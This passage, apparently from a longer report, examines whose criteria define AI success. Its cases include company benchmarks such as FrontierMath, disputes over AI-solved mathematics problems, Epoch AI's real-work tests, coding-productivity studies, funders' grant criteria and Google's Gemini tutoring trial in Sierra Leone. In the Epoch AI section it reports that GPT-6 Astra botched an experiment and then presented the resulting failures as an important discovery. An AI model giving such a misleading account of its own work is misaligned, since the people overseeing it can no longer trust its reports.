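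The drawback of rotation is that each new assessor has to learn how the department works. Disclosing who paid doesn't change the sums, but it lets readers treat a glowing report with suspicion. Kim and colleagues suggest that regularly publishing assurance reports could also put pressure on organisations that would otherwise treat assurance as a formality. That depends on whether journalists, customers or applicants read the reports and can act on them.

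None of this removes the assessor's own values. Kim and colleagues based their idea of good practice on earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems, and they give every item in the scoring guide equal weight. As a result, a team that documents nothing at one stage can get the same overall grade as a team that has done nothing to reduce severe, likely risks from its system. A benefits applicant would probably consider the second failure much worse. The scoring rules are public, so the applicant can see what to object to, but the framework doesn't require anyone to change the rules in response.

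## Whether company yardsticks capture what others value

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes the model's scores on several benchmarks, and journalists, customers and investors treat high scores as a sign of success. It hardly matters that the company chose the benchmarks if the scores rise and fall with the things other people care about. Otherwise, a model can keep scoring well while the people who use it or are affected by it gain very little.

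### What research papers valued

Machine learning researchers, like AI companies, often judge AI by technical scores. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied how 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, justified their projects. Only 15 per cent connected the project to a social need, and 1 per cent discussed a possible harm. The papers mostly promoted their methods' performance, efficiency, novelty and ability to handle new data.

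These figures measure what the researchers wrote, which may not be all they cared about. A faster way to train neural networks could help thousands of later projects, and its inventors might reasonably let those projects explain the social benefits. The papers also date from before 2020, when NeurIPS began to ask for statements about broader impact. Still, a student who learned the field from these papers would have come to see a good result as a higher score, and would rarely have read about who might be worse off because of it.

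### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. It has all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI withholds so that it can test models on answers no developer has seen. Epoch AI may test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

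Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't name OpenAI as the sponsor until December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. After that, it explained who owned the benchmark and who had access to the solutions.

Epoch AI has given two accounts of what its contract with OpenAI allowed. One of its staff, replying to critics online, wrote that the contract had prevented it from disclosing who paid and how much of the data OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's official clarification said that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if Epoch AI was allowed to say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI". The second is more embarrassing because it means Epoch AI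 could have told every contributor about the sponsorship but didn't. The clarification also leaves open whether Epoch AI could have told contributors that the sponsor would receive their solutions, which is probably what many of them most wanted to know.

OpenAI's access also raised doubts about its scores, since a model that has trained on the answers can repeat them. Branford and Kraft note that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI was still finalising the set of 50 problems when it published its clarification, so it hadn't yet used that set to check the score OpenAI had announced for o3.

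Even a finished set of 50 gives only a rough check. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems will usually score between 13 and 37 per cent on 50 of them, due to chance. The set would expose a company that had trained heavily on the other answers, but could easily miss a five-point boost.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, and later results make memorised answers a poor explanation for its models' ability. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and says the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems. A model can't memorise a solution that nobody has found, so OpenAI's yardstick measured real mathematical ability. The contributors had a separate complaint, which a valid score doesn't address. They had helped to build the yardstick without knowing it was OpenAI's, and some might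 have refused if they had known.

### Success as a sum of money

A company can also define success by profit rather than by a model's abilities. In December 2024 The Information reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest backer, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of earning its early investors about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's public charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

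Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a test for AGI that they could check. They could audit profits more easily than they could establish what "most economically valuable work" includes. But a model that did most jobs well would fail the profit test if it were sold at cost, and a mediocre one might pass by earning enough from advertising.

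In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The profit figure therefore no longer seems to determine whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, but the companies didn't say in the announcement what test the panel would apply.

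### What counts as success in mathematics

In September 2026, a public dispute began over one company yardstick, solving famous mathematical problems. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the companies' race to solve such problems.

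One of the 25 was Terence Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to using those problems as a benchmark because "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

The medallists' argument depends on how mathematicians used to solve famous problems. A solution almost always required a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing the idea, simplifying it and connecting it to older work, until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. So a solved problem was good evidence that people understood more than before. AI companies can now produce the solution without the rest, often too quickly to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. The medallists also point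 out that supervisors choose problems largely to develop students' skills, and that students lose this benefit if a machine solves the problem first.

A proof completed two months later illustrates the gap. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks and proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed the check. But people had not yet worked out why the proof works, and reading it at 1,000 lines a day would take more than 46 years. The project has succeeded completely if the criterion is a correct proof, but most of the work remains if people are meant to understand it.

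Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, didn't sign the medallists' letter. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but doesn't accept that understanding is the goal for everyone. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do that, to those who want above all to understand, and value problems because they lead to understanding. Gowers is closer to the problem-solvers and didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong.

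Gowers does agree with the medallists that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that the difference between two cubes is never itself a cube. He wrote out differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
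- Third differences: 6, 6

He noticed that taking repeated differences of *n*th powers always ends in a constant row of *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This didn't prove the theorem, and he would have scored zero on a benchmark, but noticing the pattern helped him understand difference sequences much better when he met them later.

Gowers discloses that he has contacts at OpenAI and free use of its best models, though the company has never paid him. He also has reason to resent those models, because they removed one of the main motivations for his research group, which was trying to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it.

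### Replies to the medallists

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a more direct rejection by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen also compares the loss of hard problems to the loss of the old art of finding longitude, which nobody misses now that satellites do it.

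Nguyen's comparison works well for people who use mathematics. An engineer who relies on a theorem mostly needs it to be true, just as a sailor needs the right position. The comparison works less well for a doctoral student, who tackles a hard problem partly to learn to find new ones. Nguyen's employer is one of the companies in the race, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose response appears beside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds their declaration naive. He argues that companies have commercial aims, so nobody should have expected them to share the aims of mathematicians. He adds that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for the number of results they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them.

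The companies took their yardstick from mathematicians. Gans (2026) observes in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that mathematicians themselves decided that the Millennium Problems deserved more attention. Each problem carries a $1 million prize, which goes to whoever solves it rather than whoever explains it best.

This is awkward for the medallists but doesn't refute them. When only people could solve the problems, the prizes indirectly rewarded understanding, because winners needed some. Even if the number of solved problems was an excellent proxy for understanding over 200 years, it can stop being a good one when a different kind of solver arrives.

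### Affected public or guild?

Mathematicians are an affected public, but they are also a profession with prizes, jobs and prestige to protect. Nguyen makes this point when he says AI disrupts a value system built on being first to solve something difficult.

Early-career mathematicians have more to lose than the medallists. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three doctoral students at MIT, surveyed graduate students and postdocs because medallists, AI companies and established professors had dominated the discussion. They received 268 anonymous answers from almost 60 institutions. Nearly 70 per cent of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to DeepTech, more than half of those who use AI in their research don't enjoy using it, and about 17 per cent of all respondents pay $200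 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, many because they fear falling behind.

The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it. It therefore doesn't show that 70 per cent of all young mathematicians are thinking of leaving. On the other hand, respondents answered before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, and the proof is unlikely to have reassured them.

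These researchers have a strong claim to some say in how companies announce results, credit earlier work and choose targets, because those decisions affect whether they can have a career. The medallists' claim to define the purpose of mathematics is weaker, because taxpayers fund much of the subject, and people who need secure software or better weather forecasts may care more about whether a theorem is true than whether it is well understood. The declaration also says that ideas conceived by AI can never become "fully alive" without mathematicians to develop them. If AI systems learn to explain their proofs better than professors do, that claim will look more like a defence of the profession than of understanding.

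The medallists didn't consult widely either. Tao regrets that they lacked the time for the kind of process that produced an earlier statement, the Leiden Declaration. More than 7,200 people had endorsed their text by 16 September, which suggests that the medallists spoke for many others, but signing a finished text is different from helping to write it.

### High scores and rejected work

Mathematics may be an unusual case, because few employers care whether anybody understands a proof. But the measures also give conflicting results on whether work is good enough to use, which employers do care about.

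In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. Six models tackled 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of their work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

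Suppose a task has ten requirements, and work is acceptable only if it meets all of them. A model with a 65 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, will produce acceptable work only about 1.3 per cent of the time. To do so half the time, it would need about a 93 per cent chance on each requirement.

The mistakes could also be serious. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

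The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI against another outside standard, the work of paid professionals. Human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture or video editing, with what a professional delivered, and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good.

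| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 problems solved | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
| Requirements met on Epoch AI's own work | GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Freelance projects done as well as a professional | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The tests cover different work, and the last row is for a different, older model, so the gap between 98 and 16 isn't a decline. The table does show why a buyer can't infer much about office work from a mathematics score. The last figure is also rising quickly, since the best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index first appeared.

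Epoch AI repeated its test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. So even the best benchmark results available didn't guarantee work that this one employer would accept.

Epoch AI's test has its own bias. Before the October test, Epoch AI removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and the company now partly automates that step. If a tester drops each task that AI masters, AI will fail all the remaining tasks, however much it improves. The staff who set the standard may also be strict about work that could replace their own. But the test does measure what one employer needs, and that employer bears the consequences.

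### More code, slightly more software

Two 2026 studies of programmers reached verdicts that seem to conflict because they counted different things. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise, so the effort succeeded by the firm's criterion.

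According to MIT Sloan's account of research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. A team that used to make 100 changes for every 10 releases might now make 280 changes and 13 releases, which is more than twice as many changes per release.

Both findings can be right. Programmers still have to review code, test it and decide what is worth building, and AI may speed up these steps much less than writing the code. Developers who know their employer counts pull requests can also split one change into two. A steady reversal rate doesn't rule this out, and it still allows the number of mistakes to grow. If a firm reverses 2% of its changes and goes from 100 changes to 200, it reverses 4 instead of 2.

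Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value. A hospital's scheduling system may help thousands of patients without being publicly downloaded, and new software may need years to find its users. But people who use software and never write it have little reason to care about pull requests, so the 30 per cent figure is closer to what the public gets than the 180 per cent figure.

### A charge of injustice

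Branford and Kraft argue that the culture of benchmarks is unjust, in addition to the problem of inaccurate measurement. They borrow their terms from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose definition of oppression includes ordinary social arrangements that stop people from developing and using their abilities, even if nobody intends this. Young described five forms of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in AI research.

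Branford and Kraft see exploitation in public benchmarks, because thousands of researchers work to improve the scores but mostly the large companies can turn the improvements into products and influence. They also see marginalisation, because laboratories without expensive computers can't compete, and researchers who work on less common languages get little recognition when most popular benchmarks test only English. They see powerlessness both in users who must take the scores on trust and in researchers who compete under rules they didn't set. Finally, they see cultural imperialism, in which one group's outlook passes for a neutral standard. Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 sets of benchmark questions and found that several had disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. A company that trains its model to do well on those questions has little reason to pay for data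 about other places.

Some companies have cheated. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. But their argument doesn't depend on cheating. They believe most researchers mean well, and that the harm comes from many reasonable people following the same rules. They call the injustice "avoidable", a term from the philosopher Maeve McKeown, because powerful companies could change the rules and haven't.

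They also answer two objections. The first is that anyone may publish a benchmark. They reply that very few benchmarks become standards, and that those few increasingly come from rich institutions. The second is that advanced research is bound to be expensive. They reply that it looks that way only because present benchmarks define an advance so narrowly.

The argument is strongest for people who speak languages that popular benchmarks ignore. They will probably get a worse chatbot, and they had no part in choosing the benchmarks. The argument is weaker for AI researchers, many of whom have well-paid jobs and can change employers. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that these researchers look like the professionals whom Young's definition of the powerless excludes. Branford and Kraft also give examples but do not estimate how much harm benchmarks cause or how much better the alternatives would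 be. A public benchmark can also help outsiders, since a small laboratory that beats a famous company on a well-known test gets attention it could never afford to buy.

Branford and Kraft want communities to run tests for particular places and uses, and to keep the benefits of their own work. They also want regulators to give people somewhere to challenge the results. They don't think letting the public vote on chatbot answers, as the website Chatbot Arena does, is enough, because companies can use the votes as free labour and the voters never get to discuss what a good answer is.

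### The case for company benchmarks

Companies have the money to pay for good tests. Epoch AI approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, which also supplied technical expertise. Epoch AI argues that industry sponsors make a benchmark more influential. Even if OpenAI's money compromised FrontierMath, the benchmark might not have existed without it, and outsiders would then have known less about how quickly AI was improving at mathematics.

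Companies also have reasons to want accurate tests. A company that misjudges its own models can waste a lot of money on the wrong training methods, and rivals and customers will eventually notice if the scores are meaningless. Problems with definite answers are useful because a computer can mark them cheaply and in the same way for every model. Epoch AI's tests of real work need human judges, so few organisations could run them for every new release.

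Another argument is that tests should focus on the work where AI is worth the most. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which presents a commercial benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. They deliberately leave out government and real estate, reasoning that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models and that a test of those models should therefore focus on the fields where they will have the most impact.

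That is sensible for an investor who wants to follow the most advanced models. It doesn't help the benefits department, whose work is in a field the test omits, let alone the department's applicants. The amount a department can pay for software doesn't reflect how much a correct decision matters to someone who depends on benefits. Company benchmarks can accurately measure the abilities they cover and still leave out whole areas of life because there is little money in them.

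### Evidence that would help decide

Researchers could partly test whether a company's scores track what others value. They could rank ten models by the company's benchmark, then ask people affected by some use of AI to write their own test before seeing any results. If the two tests put 40 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order, the company's benchmark is a good guide to what those people want. If the tests agree on only about 23 pairs, the benchmark is no better than chance.

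Even if a company and applicants ranked ten fraud detectors in the same order, the applicants might find none of them acceptable. The best detector might still produce four wrongful flags for every error it finds, when applicants will accept only one. Researchers would therefore have to compare which models each group finds acceptable, as well as how each group ranks them.

For mathematics, they could follow the AI proofs of 2026 for ten years and compare them with human proofs of similar importance, counting how many have a shorter version that people can read, how many appear in graduate courses, and how many have led to new ideas. If mathematicians absorb the AI proofs as quickly as they absorbed earlier ones, Nguyen's optimism will look justified. If most of the proofs remain unread, the medallists will have been right that solving problems no longer brings understanding, though mathematicians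 at the problem-solving end of Gowers's spectrum might not mind much.

A firm could give AI tools to randomly chosen software teams and ask the programs' users a year later whether the programs had improved, without telling the users which teams had the tools. Firms already hold most of the data for such a trial. The benefits department likewise holds the records of what happened to the people its tool flagged, and applicants can't study those outcomes unless the department shares the records.

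## Whether charitable funders' criteria match communities' aims

Charitable funders have no shareholders to satisfy, so they are free to judge a project by what matters most to the people it should help. Two studies led by Hongjin Lin at Harvard suggest that funders often leave those people's aims out. Both looked at "AI for social good", the usual name for projects, often grant-funded, that apply AI to problems such as health, hunger or disaster relief. One examined what funders ask for in writing, and the other what community organisations hoped for and what they got.

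### What funders ask for

*Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) analyses 35 public funding documents from 2017 to 2025: 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements, worth about $410 million in total. The 23 funders include charities such as the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, but also government agencies and companies such as Google and Microsoft. The researchers searched the web much as an applicant would, then read the documents closely for recurring themes.

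Funders rarely specified how they would judge a system once people were using it, or who would judge it. Applicants had to infer this from the selection criteria. In its 2018 AI Impact Challenge, which offered $25 million to 20 organisations, Google assessed applications on impact, use of AI, feasibility and scalability. "Impact" meant a clear plan to deploy an AI model, and in one question Google suggested "metrics around speed, accuracy, cost, or scalability". A charity that could help more people by hiring nurses than by using AI would not have met these criteria.

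Microsoft announced that its AI for Earth programme would "demonstrate" how AI can deliver results faster and more accurately. A funder that aims to demonstrate a benefit has little reason to pay anyone to look for harm.

When funders asked applicants to involve communities, they mostly meant consultation, the weakest of the four modes of participation that Delgado and colleagues describe. Consultation also tended to come late. Google, for example, told applicants to identify the partners and experts "needed for implementation", and by that stage somebody has already chosen the problem and probably the model. Funders routinely offered technical training and free computing, but Lin and colleagues found none that explicitly offered training in how to work with communities. The typical grant lasted a year and a half, and few funders provided money to keep a system running afterwards.

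### Funders that asked for more

Science Foundation Ireland came closest to giving beneficiaries a say in the success criterion. For a 2019 prize, it required each team to include a "societal impact champion", who would help identify the problem and advise on the solution. It also wanted the key measures of success "identified through engagement with stakeholders and beneficiaries". However, a team could satisfy this with a survey, and only academic researchers could apply.

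The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, scored applicants on their "participatory approach". Applicants had to ensure that the local community could keep using and maintaining the dataset, and had to share the benefits with the people who provided the data. These criteria give the community more of a claim to the results than a say in what the dataset is for.

Wellcome's 2024 mental health prize for Africa gave engagement with communities and other partners 10 per cent of an application's score. Full marks for engagement could therefore offset a deficit of about 11 points out of 100 on everything else, which would decide a close contest but not rescue a technically weak bid. Two other rules probably matter more: every team had to include people with lived experience of mental health problems, and the selection panel was to include a "lived experience expert". The panel seat is a small step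 towards letting communities decide which projects get grants.

An earlier round in the UK and South Africa attracted fewer South African applications than Wellcome expected. Wellcome held feedback sessions, then brought in the African Population and Health Research Center to help design and run the next prize. A funder can therefore change its approach in response to feedback, even if it still controls the money.

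These documents show what funders asked for, but not what the funded teams did. A team may have worked with a community for years even though the call never mentioned communities, or may have promised engagement and held a single meeting. The sample includes only English-language documents that the searches found, and all the funders are based in richer countries. Lin and colleagues also began from the view that partnerships in this field are unequal, and their method relies on interpretation, so another team might have sorted some of the documents differently.

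### What community organisations wanted

Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people for the earlier study, *Come to us first* (2024). The interviewees had worked on 14 AI projects for non-profits, international bodies and government agencies. Their partners were mostly universities, companies and short fellowship programmes. Many interviewees had expected a working product, but only two projects had been deployed. One was a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, and the other was a platform that helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections.

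Three of the undeployed projects show how the aims differed.

| Project | What the technical team produced | What the organisation wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model for Indigenous languages | Publications | Indigenous speakers using the model |
| Model to prioritise environmental complaints | Accuracy above 90% in early tests | A system in everyday use |
| Language model to analyse policy documents | A publication about the model | A tool that fills in a spreadsheet at the press of a button |

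The interviewee from the language organisation said that publication was "not a priority for us" and that they cared about how many Indigenous people were using the model. The interviewee on the second project distrusted the high accuracy and suspected that the model had only learned the quirks of its training data. So the organisations could judge a technical metric better than the people who reported it.

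Funders influenced these results from the start. The organisation with the policy documents had sent a technology company several ideas for a grant. The company chose one that wasn't the organisation's priority and provided a student team for three months, after which the work stopped. Another interviewee, who was building a platform for humanitarian data, described adding "all the things the funder wants to see in it". The interviewee warned that such a product may never work in the field because nobody else wants it in that form.

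The organisations did benefit from the technical measures, because a model that performed well could impress their managers or help them win the next grant. Many interviewees also lowered their expectations as their projects went on, and came to value what they had learned even if they had no product. This is a problem for funders that rely on a final satisfaction survey, because people who have given up on the original goal may still call the project worthwhile. Writing the goal down at the start would let funders see how expectations had changed.

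In both deployed projects, the community organisation had approached the technical team with a specific need, helped to choose the solution, and arranged staff training. One organisation picked a simple linear regression over an advanced AI tool that would have needed highly trained analysts. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend that community organisations share project leadership from the beginning.

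This is plausible, but two successes are very little evidence. Seven of the interviewees, half the sample, had started their projects on behalf of their organisations, and both deployed projects were among those seven. Even if who started a project made no difference, both successes would fall in that half about 23 per cent of the time.

The figure of two in 14 also calls for some caution. The researchers contacted 50 organisations, of which 14 replied, and some of the projects were still under way. They looked for projects with a public profile in English, which may have had more resources than most. The study had no comparison group, and companies also abandon AI tools, such as the document-tagging system that Kim and colleagues assessed.

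The researchers interviewed the organisations' staff, not the farmers, refugees or speakers the organisations serve. Staff have their own reasons for joining a project, such as cutting their workload or raising money. They also don't always agree with their employers. The interviewee on the policy-document project wanted only a proof of concept, while colleagues expected a finished tool. Using the organisation's criterion instead of the funder's would bring the decision closer to the community, but the people it serves might still want something else.

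### The funders' best case

A funder could accept most of these complaints and reply that the answer is better measurement. Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, set out four levels at which to evaluate an AI product. The Agency Fund, which supports projects in poorer countries, first developed the framework, and J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials, has also published it. For a helpline that advises pregnant women, the levels would work roughly like this:

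1. Model: does the AI give accurate, sympathetic answers and pass emergencies to a nurse?
2. Product: do women use the helpline and come back to it?
3. User: do they learn the danger signs, feel more confident and seek care when they need it?
4. Impact: are mothers and babies healthier than they would have been without it, and is the improvement worth the cost?

The framework advises funders to ask for these tests in order. A trial of infant health wastes money if the AI gives bad advice or nobody calls, and the early tests are much cheaper. A developer can change the AI's instructions and test it again within days, whereas retraining call-centre staff takes far longer.

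This would have dealt with the main complaint about the Indigenous language model. Accuracy belongs to the first level, and a model that few speakers use fails at the second, however many papers it leads to. The fourth level also protects communities from products that people enjoy but that don't benefit them. Abrol and colleagues cite Letrus, a Brazilian platform that uses AI to comment on students' essays. A randomised trial in Espírito Santo found that students with access to it wrote more essays and scored higher on a national writing test. The state then expanded the programme to all its schools.

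The Center for Global Development, a think tank, worked with the Agency Fund and the research group IDinsight to publish a playbook that includes similar questions. In December 2026 it added case studies, introduced in its *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*, because organisations using the playbook wanted to see how their peers applied it. The case studies are a sensible response to the people who run the tools, but pregnant women and farmers would need another way to influence what those organisations measure.

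The framework does leave room for them at the first level. Evaluators write ideal answers to a set of typical messages, then mark the AI's answers against them. In one example, a woman writes that her mother-in-law is angry with her, and the AI replies that this isn't a medical matter. The reply gets 4 out of 5 for relevance and 3 each for empathy and completeness, or 67 per cent overall. When a woman reports a headache, vomiting and blurred vision, the AI offers a nurse and gets 93 per cent.

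Someone had to decide that empathy counts as much as completeness, but a pregnant woman might prefer to give nearly all the weight to recognising emergencies. Abrol and colleagues note that either experts or representative users usually write the ideal answers. A funder could insist on users, which would cost little and give them some control over what "good" means. But users who wrote the ideal answers still wouldn't have chosen the helpline's purpose. At the framework's third level, evaluators check whether users change in line with the product's "intended purpose", but the framework doesn't specify who sets that purpose.

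### The Sierra Leone trial

Google's trial of its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone reached the fourth level. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports the results for 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Guided Learning, a version of Gemini that asks questions and gives hints instead of simply answering. In these classes, pairs of students shared a device for about half of their mathematics lessons over eight weeks, while the other classes had their normal lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same training, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

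The average score in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is so large for eight weeks partly because students in those countries usually learn little in a year.

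The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. In the analysis plan for *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar said they would interpret two estimates together as the main results. The published headline figure is the one that adjusts for students' earlier scores. The other is 0.216, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The adjustment is reasonable, because the Gemini classes started slightly behind, but the two estimates together are less conclusive than the headline figure.

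Stronger students gained the most. According to the researchers' model, a student who began one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who began the same distance below gained only about 0.06. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35, but grade 7 students with Gemini did 0.08 worse than those without it. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so the difference between grades could easily be due to chance. Google and Fab AI reported it in an appendix. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, mentions the gap between stronger and weaker students but not the one between grades.

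The project's success therefore depends on the criterion.

| Possible criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Average mathematics scores rise | Met, by 0.258 standard deviations |
| Weaker students gain at least as much as stronger ones | Not met |
| Scores rise in both grades | Not met |
| Students stay in class | Possibly met: 93.3% of those who took the first test also took the last, against 90.7% without Gemini |
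| Classes cover the topics planned for the term | Unknown, though two teachers described disruption |
| Students read English better | Unknown, since students took a reading test only at the start |

The researchers looked at who took the last test mainly to check that the two groups remained comparable. A parent might see those figures as a result in themselves, because fewer than two-thirds of Sierra Leone's students finish junior secondary school. The difference between the groups is only weak evidence about dropout, since students can miss a test without leaving school. But it shows that judging a project by a criterion from outside the research team could make it look better as well as worse.

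### Who chose test scores?

Fab AI, which led the evaluation, registered the trial publicly in September 2025, shortly before lessons with Gemini began. The registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), lists mathematics achievement as the only outcome. The later analysis plan adds that English comprehension is "not an outcome of interest". Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the Gates Foundation supported the work.

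Registering the outcome in advance prevented the researchers from trying a dozen measures and publishing the best one. It also meant that anyone who wanted a different measure had to ask before the trial started. Parents gave consent, and teachers discussed their experience in focus groups, but those took place after the trial.

Google has a good answer to the charge that it imposed a foreign measure of success, because Sierra Leone's education ministry collaborated on the trial and authorised it, the tests followed the national curriculum, and the education minister welcomed the results. Parents who want their children to pass examinations would probably have chosen mathematics scores too. If a ministry can speak for parents on what schools should teach, it can reasonably do so on what a tutor should achieve.

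But the ministry may not have known what teachers would notice. In four focus groups of four or five teachers each, 11 teachers said that poor reading or writing made it hard for students to use Gemini, and nine mentioned power or internet failures. Others found that Gemini gave students in the same room different questions, or moved on to angles in a lesson about whole numbers. If the researchers had held these discussions first, they might have counted the lessons lost to power cuts, or set a minimum gain for students who were behind.

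Teachers might also have asked what would happen after the trial. During it, each school had a monitor on site to charge the devices and deal with technical problems. Most schools don't have such a person, and someone would have to keep paying for the devices and the internet connection. A head teacher might therefore judge the tutor by its results in the second year, without the monitor. Lin and colleagues found little funding for that stage.

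The trial also shows why a funder shouldn't rely on teachers' impressions alone. Teachers worried about literacy, but the measured benefit didn't clearly depend on how well students could read at the start. The teachers were also very enthusiastic, and 11 wanted more students to have access, yet their praise gave no sign that the grade 7 classes might have gained nothing. Test scores and teachers' experience each reflected something the other missed, so there is a good case for using both.

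Google and Fab AI acknowledge that they want the gap to narrow, with students who start behind gaining the most. Ghahramani says that Google DeepMind will run trials in more countries and look at more than test scores, including students' awareness of their own thinking (metacognition). This would broaden the criteria, but the sponsor would still choose them.

### Asking before the trial starts

Those further trials offer a cheap way to find out whether sponsors and communities want different things. Before assigning any classes, Fab AI could ask a random sample of parents, teachers and students at each school which results would make the tutor worth having, and which would make them want to stop using it. It could then register their most common answers alongside its own. If most people name mathematics scores, Google's choice was a good one. If they name reading or help for weaker students,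 and the tutor passes Google's test but fails theirs, communities have lost something by not being asked. The questions would need to be open, because people choosing from a list of the sponsor's outcomes couldn't name any others.

Testing whether shared criteria lead to better projects would take a larger experiment. Funders could choose half of their successful applicants at random and require them to agree on the success criteria with the people they serve before choosing a technology. The other half would get the same money and time. If the requirement raised the share of projects that reach deployment from two in 14 (about 14 per cent) to 30 per cent, a trial would need about 110 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Google's AI Impact Challenge supported only 20 organisations, so several funders would have to work together.

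Evaluators shouldn't measure only whether a system was deployed, because a useless system can be deployed. They could return two years after the grants end, check every project against both the funder's criteria and the community's, and ask the farmers or patients whether they still use the system and would miss it.

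## Whether consulting affected people changes government projects

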